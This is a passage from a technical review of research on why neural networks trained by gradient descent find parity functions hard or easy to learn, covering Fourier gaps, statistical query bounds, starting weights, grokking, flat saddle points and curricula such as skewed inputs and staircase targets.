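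The gradient on the relevant weights is thus three times as large as on the others, and here has the opposite sign. After one step of size 1, w1 and w2 are about 1.19 and the other weights about 0.94. The unit still cannot compute XOR, but the two relevant bits can already be identified from its weights, though not from its accuracy.

In general, multiplying the label by a relevant bit removes that bit from the product and leaves k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit adds it and leaves k + 1. A unit has a Fourier gap if its coefficients on sets of k − 1 bits are clearly larger in magnitude than those on sets of k + 1. For majority with n odd and k even, the ratio of these magnitudes is (n − k)/(k − 1). This ratio is 3 in the example above but 1 at n = 7 and k = 4, where there is no gap.

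As n grows, the ratio improves but both coefficients shrink. The larger one is of order 1/n^((k−1)/2), and detecting an average that small takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. At n = 31 and k = 4, a single batch needs a few million strings to separate the relevant weights from the rest reliably. But with n = 30, k = 4 and one string per batch, runs by Barak and colleagues succeeded within 100,000 steps, and so used at most 100,000 strings. Training evidently accumulates the signal over many steps. The researchers also observed that the gap tends to widen during training, which their proof doesn't account for.

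Biases matter when k is odd. If a unit has no bias, flipping every bit of the string flips its on/off state (ties aside), so its coefficients on sets of two, four or any larger even number of bits are all 0, and the first gradient contains no information about a parity of three bits. With +1/−1 inputs, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases cannot even represent that parity. The difference between its outputs on a string and on the flipped string is a weighted sum of the bits. To represent the parity, this sum would need to have the same sign as the parity on every string, which no weighted sum can do. An experimenter who leaves out the biases can therefore mistake a network that cannot represent the rule for one that failed to learn it.

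### What the proof for MLPs requires

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove that SGD trains an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on sparse parity. The number of hidden units depends on k but not on n. The proof requires a special random choice of starting weights from +1 and −1, an even k, an odd n, and an n larger than some multiple of k⁴ times a logarithm. Each batch must also contain on the order of n^k strings, enough for the relevant bits to stand out after one step.

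The experiments also worked without these conditions, including with Gaussian and uniform starting weights and with a single string per step. Extending the proof to such weights would require showing that units with them also have a large enough Fourier gap. Measurements on trained networks suggest that they do, with gaps within a small constant factor of majority's, but this has not been proved for general weights.

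### A plateau that requires no chance events

To explain the sudden drop, Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network whose training they could follow exactly. It divides the input into k equal blocks, computes one weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the k sums. Each block contains exactly one relevant bit.

In this network the average gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For k = 3, if all the weights start at 1, the three relevant weights stay equal, and their common value w grows at the rate w². The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time t in suitable units, so w is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

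The irrelevant weights stay at 1 and together act as noise. With 10,000 bits in each block, this noise has a typical size of 100, and w has to reach about 35 before the error falls to 49 percent, which happens at t = 0.97. The error reaches zero just before t = 1, so the network appears to have learned nothing for about 97 percent of its training time. Throughout training, w grows smoothly, and no random event causes the drop in error.

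For this design, the researchers also proved that SGD succeeds with any batch size, even one string at a time. However, they guaranteed success only within about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and they assumed that the experimenter has divided the bits so that each block contains one relevant bit.

### Sign SGD with about n^(k−1) examples

The proof for MLPs by Barak and colleagues needs on the order of n^(k+1) examples in total. Kou and colleagues reduced this to n^(k−1) times logarithmic factors. Their method for XOR works for larger k if each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k instead of squaring it. The number of training steps then grows only as the logarithm of n.

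The Fourier gap is exact when the activation is a k-th power. The slope of (w·x)^k is k·(w·x)^(k−1), which expands into products of at most k − 1 bits. A relevant weight's average gradient comes from a product of exactly k − 1 bits and has size k! when the starting weights are +1 or −1. An irrelevant weight's average gradient is zero because it would have to come from a product of k + 1 bits, and the expansion has none.

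The remaining difficulty is random error. For k = 3, the error in each gradient is about 5.2n/√B in a batch of B strings, and the signal is 6. At n = 100, a threshold of 3 cleanly separates one unit's relevant weights from the others if the batch has roughly 365,000 strings. That is 37 times n², so the constant factor left out of the order of growth is large.

The total agrees with the SQ bound. Each example contributes to n averages per hidden unit, one for each input weight, so n^(k−1) examples correspond to about n^k queries. But the method keeps the restrictions it had for XOR, and its batches are of order n^(k−1). The experimenter also has to know k to choose the power, because a smaller power would give the relevant weights no signal at the start.

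### Trading examples for width

These proofs use new strings at every step. Edelman and colleagues instead studied fixed training sets, and described learning as a trade between data, width, time and luck. Their version of the SQ bound counts one query for each weight at each step and takes 1/τ² to be about the number of examples. Ignoring logarithms, a network that is to learn every k-bit parity with probability above δ needs

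examples × weights × steps ≥ (δ/2) × number of k-bit subsets.

More of one resource can therefore make up for a shortage of another, as can many attempts that each have a small chance δ of success. The formula is a guide to growth at large n, but it cannot predict whether a small experiment will succeed. With 3 relevant bits out of 100, half the number of subsets is 80,850. A network with 10 hidden units has 1,021 weights, so with 100 examples the product already exceeds 80,850 after one step. This means the bound doesn't explain any of the failures that Edelman and colleagues saw at this size.

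They also proved that one can buy a smaller training set with a wider network. In their construction, each hidden unit starts with s randomly chosen weights at 1 and the rest at 0. A unit whose s inputs happen to include all the relevant bits has to find them among only s candidates, so the signal it receives is stronger. With n = 100 and k = 4, the two ends of the trade look like this:

| Inputs per unit (s) | Share of units that include all 4 relevant bits | Order of examples needed to detect the gap, s³ |
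|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 11,900 | 1,331 |
| 51 | 1 in 16 | 132,651 |

Going from 51 inputs to 11 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100, but the network needs about 760 times as many hidden units to have the same chance of containing a lucky one. Edelman and colleagues compare such units to winning lottery tickets. Their full theorem requires about n² times as many examples, although they say a change to the training method can remove this extra factor.

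When s is smaller than k, each lucky unit starts with only some of the relevant bits, and training has to find the rest. The result for this case is weaker. It shows that after one step the network contains a smaller network that approximately computes the parity, but not that further training would single it out.

### About 200,000 training runs

Experiments by Edelman and colleagues supported the tradeoff between examples and width. They ran 50 trials on the parity of 3 bits out of 100 for each combination of width and training-set size. Wide networks often succeeded with far fewer than n³ = 1,000,000 examples, and with 1,000 to 6,000 examples, the share of successful runs rose with width. A kernel method that has to handle every triple needs about 145,000 examples to reach a mean squared error of 0.1, so the wide networks were not simply fitting fixed features.

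Wider networks also took fewer steps. Classical bounds that depend only on the number of functions a network can fit would predict that extra width makes generalization worse, since a wider network has more ways to memorize its training set. Sparse starting weights raised the success rate further and reduced the examples and steps needed, with two nonzero weights per hidden unit working best. Ordinary random weights also worked, both in these experiments and in those of Barak and colleagues.

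In networks of moderate width, adding training examples sometimes lowered the success rate and lengthened training before further examples improved both. The effect disappeared in wider networks. Someone who measures sample complexity by increasing the number of examples m until training first succeeds could therefore find that a slightly larger training set fails.

Edelman and colleagues then tried wide, sparsely initialized MLPs on 16 real tabular classification tasks, a setting where decision-tree methods usually do well. Greater width almost always helped. Sparse weights helped on some tasks, especially with very small training sets, and some of the networks beat tuned random forests, which average many decision trees. The researchers call these comparisons preliminary.

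The conditions behind the main results on parity differ a great deal:

| Result | Starting weights | Strings per step | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, proof for MLPs | special choice of +1 and −1 | order n^k | k even, n odd and large |
| Barak and colleagues, proof for multiplied sums | all equal, or random | any number | one relevant bit in each block |
| Barak and colleagues, experiments | uniform, Gaussian or +1/−1 | 1 to 1,024 | n up to 30, k up to 4 in the main runs |
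| Kou and colleagues, proof | +1/−1 | order n^(k−1) | power-k units, fixed output weights |
| Edelman and colleagues, proof for s > k | s ones per unit, the rest 0 | the whole training set | k even, width of order (n/s)^k |
| Edelman and colleagues, experiments | ordinary or sparse | small batches from a fixed set | width 10 to 100,000 |

### Grokking on small training sets

Training repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples can produce grokking. Barak and colleagues observed it in MLPs trained with weight decay on far fewer than n^k examples, most clearly at intermediate dataset sizes. With too little data, the networks memorized the examples and their test error never improved. With plenty of data, training and test error fell together.

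Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradient descent's uneven speed. A layer's gradient is a table of numbers that can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength. Ordinary gradient descent moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. If the network can fit the training examples along strong directions but the general rule depends on a weak one, it memorizes first and generalizes later.

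They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has a strong input with variance 1 and a weak one with small variance ε. With a step size of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the error in the strong direction halves about every 7 steps, and the error in the weak direction about every 693. The plateau's length is of order 1/ε if the weights start large, but only of order log(1/ε) if they start small.

Their remedy, egalitarian gradient descent, keeps the directions of the gradient and sets all their strengths to 1. They tested it on parity with two-layer ReLU networks, batches of 32 strings, hinge loss and weight decay:

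| n | k | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 79,800 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 |

In all three cases, plain SGD went through a long plateau, while the new method typically reached high test accuracy within a few passes over the data. The network and the task were the same, so missing information in the training data does not explain the delay. The linear example is less informative about the cause, because its weak input is still correlated with the label, or at least lies in a direction that a linear rule can use, whereas in parity the network first has to build the useful feature.

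The method also adds computation, because it needs a matrix decomposition at each step. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch back to plain SGD when the validation loss shows that the network has generalized.

### Width, precision and time

Many of a wide network's hidden units can be redundant. A thousand units with identical weights all respond in the same way, so they provide no more information than one. Singh and colleagues therefore define effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden units' responses to a chosen accuracy.

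Singh and colleagues estimate how large this width must be before noisy gradients carry any information about the hidden bits. If the error in each gradient entry is at most τ, the critical effective width for parity is about n^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors. This bound ignores the signs of the weights. A more general bound that allows for signs gives only n^(k−2)·τ², and they don't know whether a network could exploit the difference.

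If averaging over N new examples reduces τ² to about 1/N, the result becomes

examples × effective width ≈ n^(k−1).

For n = 100 and k = 3, the product of effective width and number of examples is 10,000, ignoring constants. A network with an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000 examples, and one with an effective width of 100 would need about 100. Width substitutes exactly for examples only while the hidden units stay fixed. They change during training, so successive examples give estimates of slightly different gradients. Singh and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for the early, slow part of a run.

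To test it, they trained networks on the parity of 3 bits out of n, for n = 5, 7, 9 and 11. They estimated the effective width at every step and added up the estimates until the network reached a given accuracy. The totals roughly coincided when divided by n², the scaling the theory suggests. This is weak evidence for the exponent, because n² grows less than fivefold over that range. The estimates are also upper bounds, so they may be too high.

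A further experiment with n = 10 varied the scale of the starting weights and the weight decay. Networks with greater effective width continued to fit the training examples faster, but beyond a certain width, the time to reach good accuracy on new strings levelled off and then rose. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output weights fit the examples so quickly that little error remains to change the hidden units. The delay was shorter with stronger weight decay.

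This seems to conflict with Edelman and colleagues' finding that more width was always better, but they varied the number of hidden units with n = 100 and kept the other training settings the same, whereas Singh and colleagues used strings of 10 bits and changed the effective width through the starting scale and weight decay. Measuring effective width in the larger networks, while varying the number of units and the starting scale separately, would show which of these differences explains the apparent conflict.

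## Parity of all the bits: training time and the choice of starting weights

Full parity depends on every bit, so the learner doesn't have to find a hidden subset. Networks with ordinary starting weights still fail to learn it once the strings are moderately long, but whether a network fails depends surprisingly strongly on its starting weights.

### Training time from two to eight bits

In their 1988 study, which also counted failed XOR runs, Tesauro and Janssens mainly wanted to know how training time grows with the number of bits. They used the same procedure for longer strings. For n bits, each network had 2n hidden units and was trained on all 2^n strings. For n from 2 to 5, they searched for the learning rate, momentum and scale of starting weights that gave the shortest average training time, running each setting 10,000 times.

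| n | Average number of presentations | Presentations per string | Presentations divided by 4^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 |

The last column stays roughly constant, so training time grows about as 4^n. A power of n fits worse, because it would multiply the time by the same factor each time n doubled, whereas the time rose by a factor of 13 from 2 to 4 bits and about 400 from 4 to 8. The figures for 7 and 8 bits are the least reliable. They come from a few hundred runs with untuned settings, and Tesauro and Janssens considered them accurate only to within 50 percent. Run times also varied by orders of magnitude. The averages were calculated from speeds, which gives fast runs the most weight, so the ordinary mean time would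 be higher.

Half of the exponent comes from the design of the experiment, because the training set was the whole truth table, which doubles in size with each added bit. The other half comes from growth in the number of times each string must be presented. A lookup table needs each string only once, while the network needed about 2,000 presentations per string at n = 8. Because no strings were held out, the experiment measured optimization and not generalization.

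Tesauro and Janssens concluded that backpropagation suits only functions of low order, in Minsky and Papert's sense. If the 4^n trend continued, 50 bits would take more than 10^30 presentations. But they had varied only the scale of the random starting weights, not the kind of distribution. They had expected the best scale to shrink as n grew, but it stayed near 2.5.

### Why the statistical query bound doesn't explain the failure

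The statistical query bound depends on how many parities the learner has to tell apart. With 50 bits, there are about 1.26 × 10^14 parities of 25 bits, but only 50 parities of 49 bits and one of all 50. A learner that knows the target is full parity needs no queries. The bound rules out a method that learns every parity, but it gives no reason to expect networks to fail on full parity.

Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work in which SGD learns any parity, using a network designed specifically to carry out Gaussian elimination. A proof that gradient training fails to learn parity therefore has to assume a particular kind of network and choice of starting weights.

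*On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks* (Nachum and Yehudayoff, 2019) describes starting weights from which a network can learn parity. The input weights of each hidden unit start as all +1 or all −1, the biases increase in steps from one unit to the next, and the output weights start at zero. Each hidden unit therefore responds to the number of ones in the n-bit string. Nachum and Yehudayoff proved that SGD then learns any function of that number, including parity and majority, from on the order of n examples and in a polynomial number of updates. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an output has the right sign by a sufficient margin.

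From random starting weights, the large networks fitted the training set but still had an error near 50 percent on new strings, and the small networks couldn't fit even the training set. The designed starting weights don't fully explain this difference, because they already contain most of the counting solution. It remained unclear whether random starting weights could work without that help.

### Why equal weights help

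Suppose each weight of a hidden unit is +1 or −1, chosen at random. If a string disagrees with the weights in q positions, the weighted sum is n − 2q. Each disagreement also flips the sign of the product of the bits. The sum therefore determines the parity, apart from a fixed sign that depends on the weights.

If some of the weights have size 2, flipping one bit with a weight of 2 can change the sum by as much as flipping two bits with weights of 1. Only the single flip changes the parity, so strings with the same sum can have opposite parities, and their contributions to the gradient then largely cancel. With Gaussian weights, two strings rarely have exactly the same sum, but the sums of odd and even strings are so closely mixed that most of the signal still cancels.

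The difference already appears with three bits. If one weight of a unit without a bias is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, the corresponding bit alone determines whether the unit is on, and the unit's state has no correlation with the parity. Otherwise the unit computes the majority of the three bits, possibly with some of them inverted, and its Fourier coefficient on the parity has size 1/4. A single bit determines the state of 65 percent of units with Gaussian weights, but of no units with weights of +1 and −1.

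The gap widens quickly with n. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for a parity of k bits and random Gaussian weights, the squared coefficient averages less than 6·e^(−k/4). For full parity, this gives:

| n | Size of the coefficient with ±1 weights | Bound on its root-mean-square size with Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.056 | 0.0042 |
| 101 | 0.040 | 0.000008 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | about 10^−54 |

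Their proof has three steps:

1. The average squared coefficient equals an average over two independent strings, x and y. The quantity averaged is the parity of x times the parity of y times the chance that a random unit turns on for both.
2. That chance depends only on the angle between x and y, so one can write it as a power series in (x·y)/n.
3. The j-th power of x·y contains products of at most j different bits from each string. Against a parity of k bits, such products average to zero unless j is at least k. Only the terms from the k-th onward are left, and their total is exponentially small.

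### The proof that Gaussian starting weights fail

Small coefficients at the start don't prove that training fails, because the weights could move to a region where the gradient is large, such as the region near equal weights. Shoshani and Shamir rule out such a move for gradient descent that uses the exact average gradient over all strings and adds Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training minimizes the correlation loss, which is minus the average of the output times the label. This loss is 0 for a network that always outputs 0, and −1 for one that outputs the parity exactly.

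With such tiny gradients, the noise moves the weights on a random walk that favors no direction. A walk of this kind is very unlikely to reach the rare regions with large gradients. Let r be the number of hidden units, T the number of steps, η the learning rate, and σ the standard deviation of both the starting weights and the noise. The theorem requires n ≥ 30 and

k ≥ 72·ln(6rnσ) and k ≥ 72·ln(5rnσ²(T + 1)).

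The loss after T steps is then within e^(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least 1 − (T + 2 + η√T/(2σ))·e^(−k/18). This holds for any particular parity of k bits, including full parity.

The theorem's constants are large. For full parity with n = 1,000, 100 hidden units, 10,000 steps and σ = 1, the second condition requires 1,608 relevant bits, but the string has only 1,000. The theorem's stated conditions hold if σ is below about 0.015, and a lemma in the proof lowers this limit to about 0.013. A common choice of σ for 1,000 inputs is 1/√1000, or about 0.032, which is too large. If σ is small enough for the theorem to apply and the learning rate is 0.1, the chance of an exception is below 10^−20.

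The theorem guarantees almost nothing at the string lengths used in most experiments. At n = 50, the stated probability drops below zero after 14 steps, whatever the other settings. For 10,000 steps, it stays above zero only if the parity has at least 166 bits. The theorem establishes how the difficulty grows, but it can't explain why a network fails on 20 or 50 bits.

The noise also differs from that in ordinary SGD, which comes from the choice of examples and varies with the weights. Here, the noise added at each step has the same standard deviation as the starting weights, so after 10,000 steps the accumulated noise in each weight is 100 times as large as a typical starting weight. Shoshani and Shamir expect ordinary SGD to fail as well, but list the question as an open problem.

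There is also a gap for squared loss, which makes hidden units affect each other, so the walk may start to favor some directions. Shoshani and Shamir's proof for squared loss covers only a single ReLU unit. Such a unit can't compute parity, but for even k the right weights lower its squared error from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²), which is 0.99995 at k = 50. Noisy gradient descent does not find even this small improvement unless the number of steps is exponential in k.

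### One training step from weights of +1 and −1

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that random starting weights can work if they all have the same magnitude. Each hidden-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, so these starting weights, unlike Nachum and Yehudayoff's, don't single out the count of ones.

An example with four bits shows how training succeeds. Give the network 16 ReLU hidden units without biases, one for each possible pattern of four signs, and set the output weights to 0. One step of gradient descent on the correlation loss changes each output weight by the step size γ times the average of label × unit output. For the unit with weights 1, 1, 1, 1:

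- The string with four +1s has label +1 and makes the unit output 4.
- The four strings with a single −1 have label −1 and make it output 2.
- All the other strings leave the unit off.

The average over the 16 strings is (4 − 8)/16 = −1/4. For any other unit, the average is −1/4 times the product of the unit's weights. After the step, the network's output on the string of four +1s is −γ/4 × (4 − 8) = γ. By symmetry, its output on every string is γ times the parity, so a single step solves the problem.

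For longer strings, the network can't include every sign pattern, but a large random sample is enough. Each unit's contribution to the output has the right sign on average, and with enough units, the total has the right sign on all 2^n strings. Abbe and colleagues prove that on the order of n^4 ReLU units are enough. Capping each unit's output at 5 reduces this to the order of n², because no single unit can distort the total as much. With SGD instead of the exact gradient, the proof requires on the order of n^7 training steps for ordinary ReLU units and n³ for capped ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

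Only the output weights change in this proof. A separate theorem covers training both layers with the hinge loss, and allows the starting weights to deviate slightly from ±1. The standard deviation of these differences can be at most of order 1/n, or about 0.0003 for n = 50 with the constant in the proof.

Abbe and colleagues also prove a failure result for Gaussian weights. They define gradient alignment as the average squared difference between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on random labels. If this stays below ε while noise alone moves the weights, then with noise of size τ in each gradient entry, the accuracy after T steps is at most

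1/2 + T√ε/(2τ).

With ε = 10^−20, τ = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the limit on accuracy is 50.05 percent. For Gaussian starting weights, ε is exponentially small in n, but the theorem doesn't give the constants needed to calculate it for 50 bits. The theorem limits accuracy directly, whereas Shoshani and Shamir's limits the correlation. The size of the noise also doesn't depend on the starting weights.

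| | Shoshani and Shamir | Abbe and colleagues, Gaussian start | Abbe and colleagues, ±1 start, correlation loss | Abbe and colleagues, ±1 start, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | any parity of enough bits | parity of at least half the bits | parity of all bits, or all but a fixed number | parity of all bits |
| Network | one ReLU layer | one ReLU layer | one layer, ReLU or capped ReLU | one ReLU layer |
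| Trained weights | both layers | both layers | output layer | both layers |
| Gradient | exact average plus noise | exact average plus noise | exact average or SGD; some added noise allowed | one example at a time |
| Result | correlation stays near 0 | accuracy stays near 50 percent | every string correct | any chosen error above 0 |
| Number of steps | below exponential in k | below exponential in n | one, or polynomial with SGD | polynomial |

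Order therefore doesn't determine how hard a function is to train, although the 1988 results had suggested it did. Full parity has the highest possible order, yet a network can learn it in polynomial time from the right starting weights. Parities are still not easy in general. According to Abbe and colleagues, earlier work proved that SGD with large batches and limited gradient precision fails when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with n. The ±1 start helps because weights of equal size happen to suit a target that depends on all, or nearly all, of the bits.

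### Experiments with 50 to 200 bits

Abbe and colleagues tested the prediction on MLPs with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU units. They trained all layers with the hinge loss, in batches of 64 strings, and repeated each setting with seven random seeds. The starting weights were ±1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, rescaled to keep the inputs to each unit similar in size across values of σ.

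With 50 bits, the networks learned full parity from exact ±1 weights, and their test accuracy fell as σ rose. They still learned somewhat at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, hundreds of times the deviation that the proof allows. The pattern was the same with new strings at every step and with a fixed training set. With 100, 150 and 200 bits, the networks no longer learned at those values of σ, so the tolerance for unequal weights seems to shrink as the strings get longer. The theorems do not cover this middle range, because they guarantee success only for σ up to order 1/n and failure only above some unspecified constant.

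Other simple starting distributions failed too. One chose each weight from −2, −1, 1 and 2, which lets strings with the same weighted sum have opposite parities. Another kept the ±1 weights but set a random half, third or fifth of them to zero. A unit with a zero weight doesn't depend on the corresponding bit, so its output has no correlation with full parity. Even when only a fifth of the weights are zero, only about one unit in 5,000 has fewer than two zeros at n = 50. In a network with a single hidden layer, units with two or more zeros have an average gradient of exactly zero on the correlation loss.

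On parities of 3 and 5 bits out of 50, the choice between ±1 and Gaussian starting weights made no significant difference. Abbe and colleagues explain that sparse parity is hard because the network must find the relevant bits, which is slow from any starting distribution that treats all bits alike. Two starting distributions can therefore give similar results on sparse parity even though they give opposite results on full parity.

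They didn't tune the settings extensively because they wanted to compare starting weights under equal conditions. They tried other batch sizes and learning rates and saw no major change, and two-layer networks trained with squared loss behaved similarly. These checks make it less likely that the Gaussian failures came from one poor setting, but they are not an exhaustive search.

### SGD without added noise

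A newer theorem does not need the artificial noise, but it applies to a function related to parity, not to parity itself. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) analyse ordinary SGD on one new example at a time. Their inputs are Gaussian numbers instead of bits, and the target is sin(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length √n. On bit strings, a sine wave of suitable frequency equals parity, apart from a fixed shift or sign.

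The network adds up the outputs of its hidden units with equal weight, and training changes only the hidden units' weights. The loss is again the correlation loss, and the learning rate is at most 1/n. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for large enough n, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for e^(n^(1/3)) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2r·e^(−n^(1/3)) for r hidden units. At n = 1,000 and r = 100, that would be about 22,000 steps with a probability of at least 99 percent, if 1,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply. The result holds even if the hidden units are sine functions, which have exactly the right form for parity.

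The proof has to account for noise that depends on the data and changes during training. It shows that if the gradient carries little information and no rare examples dominate the updates, the weights behave much like a random walk and don't line up with u. This result is strong evidence that added noise isn't what makes training fail in the earlier theorems. It doesn't settle full parity on bit strings, because both the inputs and the target are different.

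### No bad minima, but a very flat saddle point

Tesauro and Janssens blamed local minima for their unsuccessful runs. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima. It uses a tree tensor network, which for parity is a binary tree with n − 1 nodes. The lowest nodes each read two bits, and every other node combines the outputs of the two nodes below it. Each node's output is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. If every node computes XOR, the top node outputs the parity.

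Many settings of the weights can give the same outputs, and a minimum-norm setting is one with the smallest sum of squared weights among them. Furman and colleagues prove that, for squared error averaged over all strings, every minimum-norm local minimum has zero error if the network can represent the target. They also prove that from any other setting with nonzero error, some continuous path leads to a lower error without the error ever rising. Training that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps keeps the weights minimum-norm if they start minimum-norm.

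Even when a path lowers the error, the error may fall very slowly along it. Suppose all the weights are 1/2. The network then outputs 1/2 for "odd" and 1/2 for "even" on every string, which is no better than guessing. These weights are a saddle point, and Furman and colleagues prove that moving a small distance s away from it lowers the error by at most a constant times s^(n/2 + 1). For 64 bits, the exponent is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the error by at most 10^−33 times that constant.

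The exponent comes from the number of nodes that must change before the output has any correlation with the parity. They include all n/2 of the lowest nodes, which must begin to respond to their bits, and the top node, which must begin to distinguish odd from even. The gain is therefore a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. For two-bit XOR in an ordinary network, by contrast, the error near the saddle point at zero falls as soon as one hidden unit's weights begin to grow.

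Furman and colleagues suggest that such flat saddle points make parity slow to learn in tree tensor networks. They haven't proved that training from typical starting weights comes close to one of them, and their theorems don't cover ordinary MLPs, some of which do have bad local minima.

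## Inputs, labels and curricula that make parity easier

Most of the failures described so far occur when the bits are independent and balanced, the label is only the parity, and the examples arrive in random order. If any of these conditions is relaxed, a network that was stuck at 50 percent accuracy may learn the same parity quickly. How hard a parity is to learn therefore also depends on the input distribution, the labels and the order of the examples.

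### Skewed inputs

Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, so its average is 0.5, and the label is x1·x2·x3. Multiplying the label by x1 leaves x2·x3, which has an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With balanced bits, this average would be 0.

An irrelevant bit also agrees with the label more often than not, because both are usually +1. The average of x4 times the label is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The covariance corrects for this by subtracting the product of the bit's average, 0.5, and the label's average, 0.125. That leaves 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 for a relevant bit and 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0 for an irrelevant one. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.22 for each relevant bit. With 1,000 examples, the covariances alone are almost always enough to pick the three relevant bits out of 100.

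For bits with average μ, the covariance is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), which shrinks quickly as k grows or the skew weakens, but even a mild skew can make a large difference. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network with 128 hidden ReLU units on the parity of 5 bits out of 128. Training failed completely with balanced bits, but the network reached a perfect solution when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. Even the least common of the 32 patterns on the relevant bits appears in about 1 percent of these strings, so the network could not have reached a perfect solution by ignoring rare cases.

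Malach and Shalev-Shwartz attribute the success to correlations between single bits and the label, but in this experiment the covariance is only 0.0015, and it takes about 400,000 examples to reduce the random error to that size. The skew also creates much larger correlations between the label and groups of bits. Multiplying the label by four of the five relevant bits leaves the fifth, which averages 0.2. The experiment shows that the skew matters, but not which of these correlations the network used.

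Daniely and Malach made parity easier while keeping each bit equally likely to be +1 or −1. Half of their strings are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. Since k is odd, the parity of the relevant bits in this half equals their shared value. The label times a relevant bit therefore averages 1 in this half and ½ overall, while the average for an irrelevant bit is 0.

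In their proof, the first gradient step makes some hidden units respond to the sum of the relevant bits. Further training then adjusts the output weights to turn this sum into a parity, much as in the counting construction. The proof requires k to be at most of order n^(1/10), so ignoring constants, even k = 3 would need about 59,000 input bits.

On these inputs, copying one relevant bit gives the correct label 75 percent of the time. Any two relevant bits agree in 75 percent of strings, compared with 50 percent for other pairs, so one could find the relevant bits without looking at the labels.

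Daniely and Malach trained networks to tell whether the digits in a strip of handwritten digits add up to an even number. With one digit per strip, a ReLU network did only slightly better than models with fixed features. With three digits, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, while the fixed-feature models barely beat chance. This supports their claim that feature learning matters, but it doesn't test the effect of skewed inputs, because about half the digits are odd and every digit in the strip affects the answer.

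### Lower-order terms and the leap

A target is also easier to learn if it contains simpler terms that lead up to the parity. Compare x1·x2·x3 with the staircase function x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, which outputs −3, −1, 1 or 3. Both depend on the same three bits, and the inputs are again balanced. Multiplying the staircase by a term that the network has already learned exposes the next bit:

| Term learned so far | Staircase times that term | New bit that stands alone |
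|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | x1 |
| x1 | 1 + x2 + x2·x3 | x2 |
| x1·x2 | x2 + 1 + x3 | x3 |

With the parity alone, no bit stands out at the start, so the network has to find all three together.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer ReLU network on a 10-step staircase on 30 bits and, separately but with the same settings, on the staircase's last term, the parity of 10 bits. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity. Its Fourier coefficients showed that it learned the staircase's terms from smallest to largest.

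The number of candidate functions can't explain this result. Choosing 10 bits out of 30 gives about 30 million possible parities but about 10^14 staircases, because the order of the bits matters in a staircase. The staircase's labels carry more information because they can take more than two values, but a few dozen examples would be enough to identify the parity's bits too.

The leap measures how many new bits a network has to find at once. Put the target's terms in some order, and count for each term the bits that no earlier term contains. The largest count is the biggest jump in that order, and the leap is the smallest such value over all possible orders. For example:

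| Target | Leap |
|---|---|
| x1·x2·x3 | 3 |
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 1 |
| x1 + x1·x2·x3 | 2 |
| x1 + x2·x3·x4 | 3, because x1 is no help with the other term |
| Majority of three bits | 1, because each bit has a term of its own |

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD with one new example per step needs about n steps to learn a target with leap 1, and about n^(L−1) steps for a larger leap L. At n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimate is 100 steps for the three-step staircase, 10,000 for x1·x2·x3 and 10^18 for a parity of 10 bits. Adding the parity of the first five of those bits to the target halves the leap and reduces the estimate to 10^8.

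The conjecture applies to targets with a fixed number of relevant bits and excludes certain exceptional coefficients. Abbe and his coauthors proved a version of it only for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, with two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. They also ran an experiment on 100-bit strings. The target was the sum of x1 and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the successive jumps were 1, 4, 4 and 5 bits. The error fell in stages, with plateaus between them, as the network learned one term after another.

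Skewed inputs work in a similar way. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that a skew in effect turns a parity into a staircase. Let z1 = x1 − 0.5, and so on, so that each z averages 0 when the bits are +1 with probability 0.75. Then

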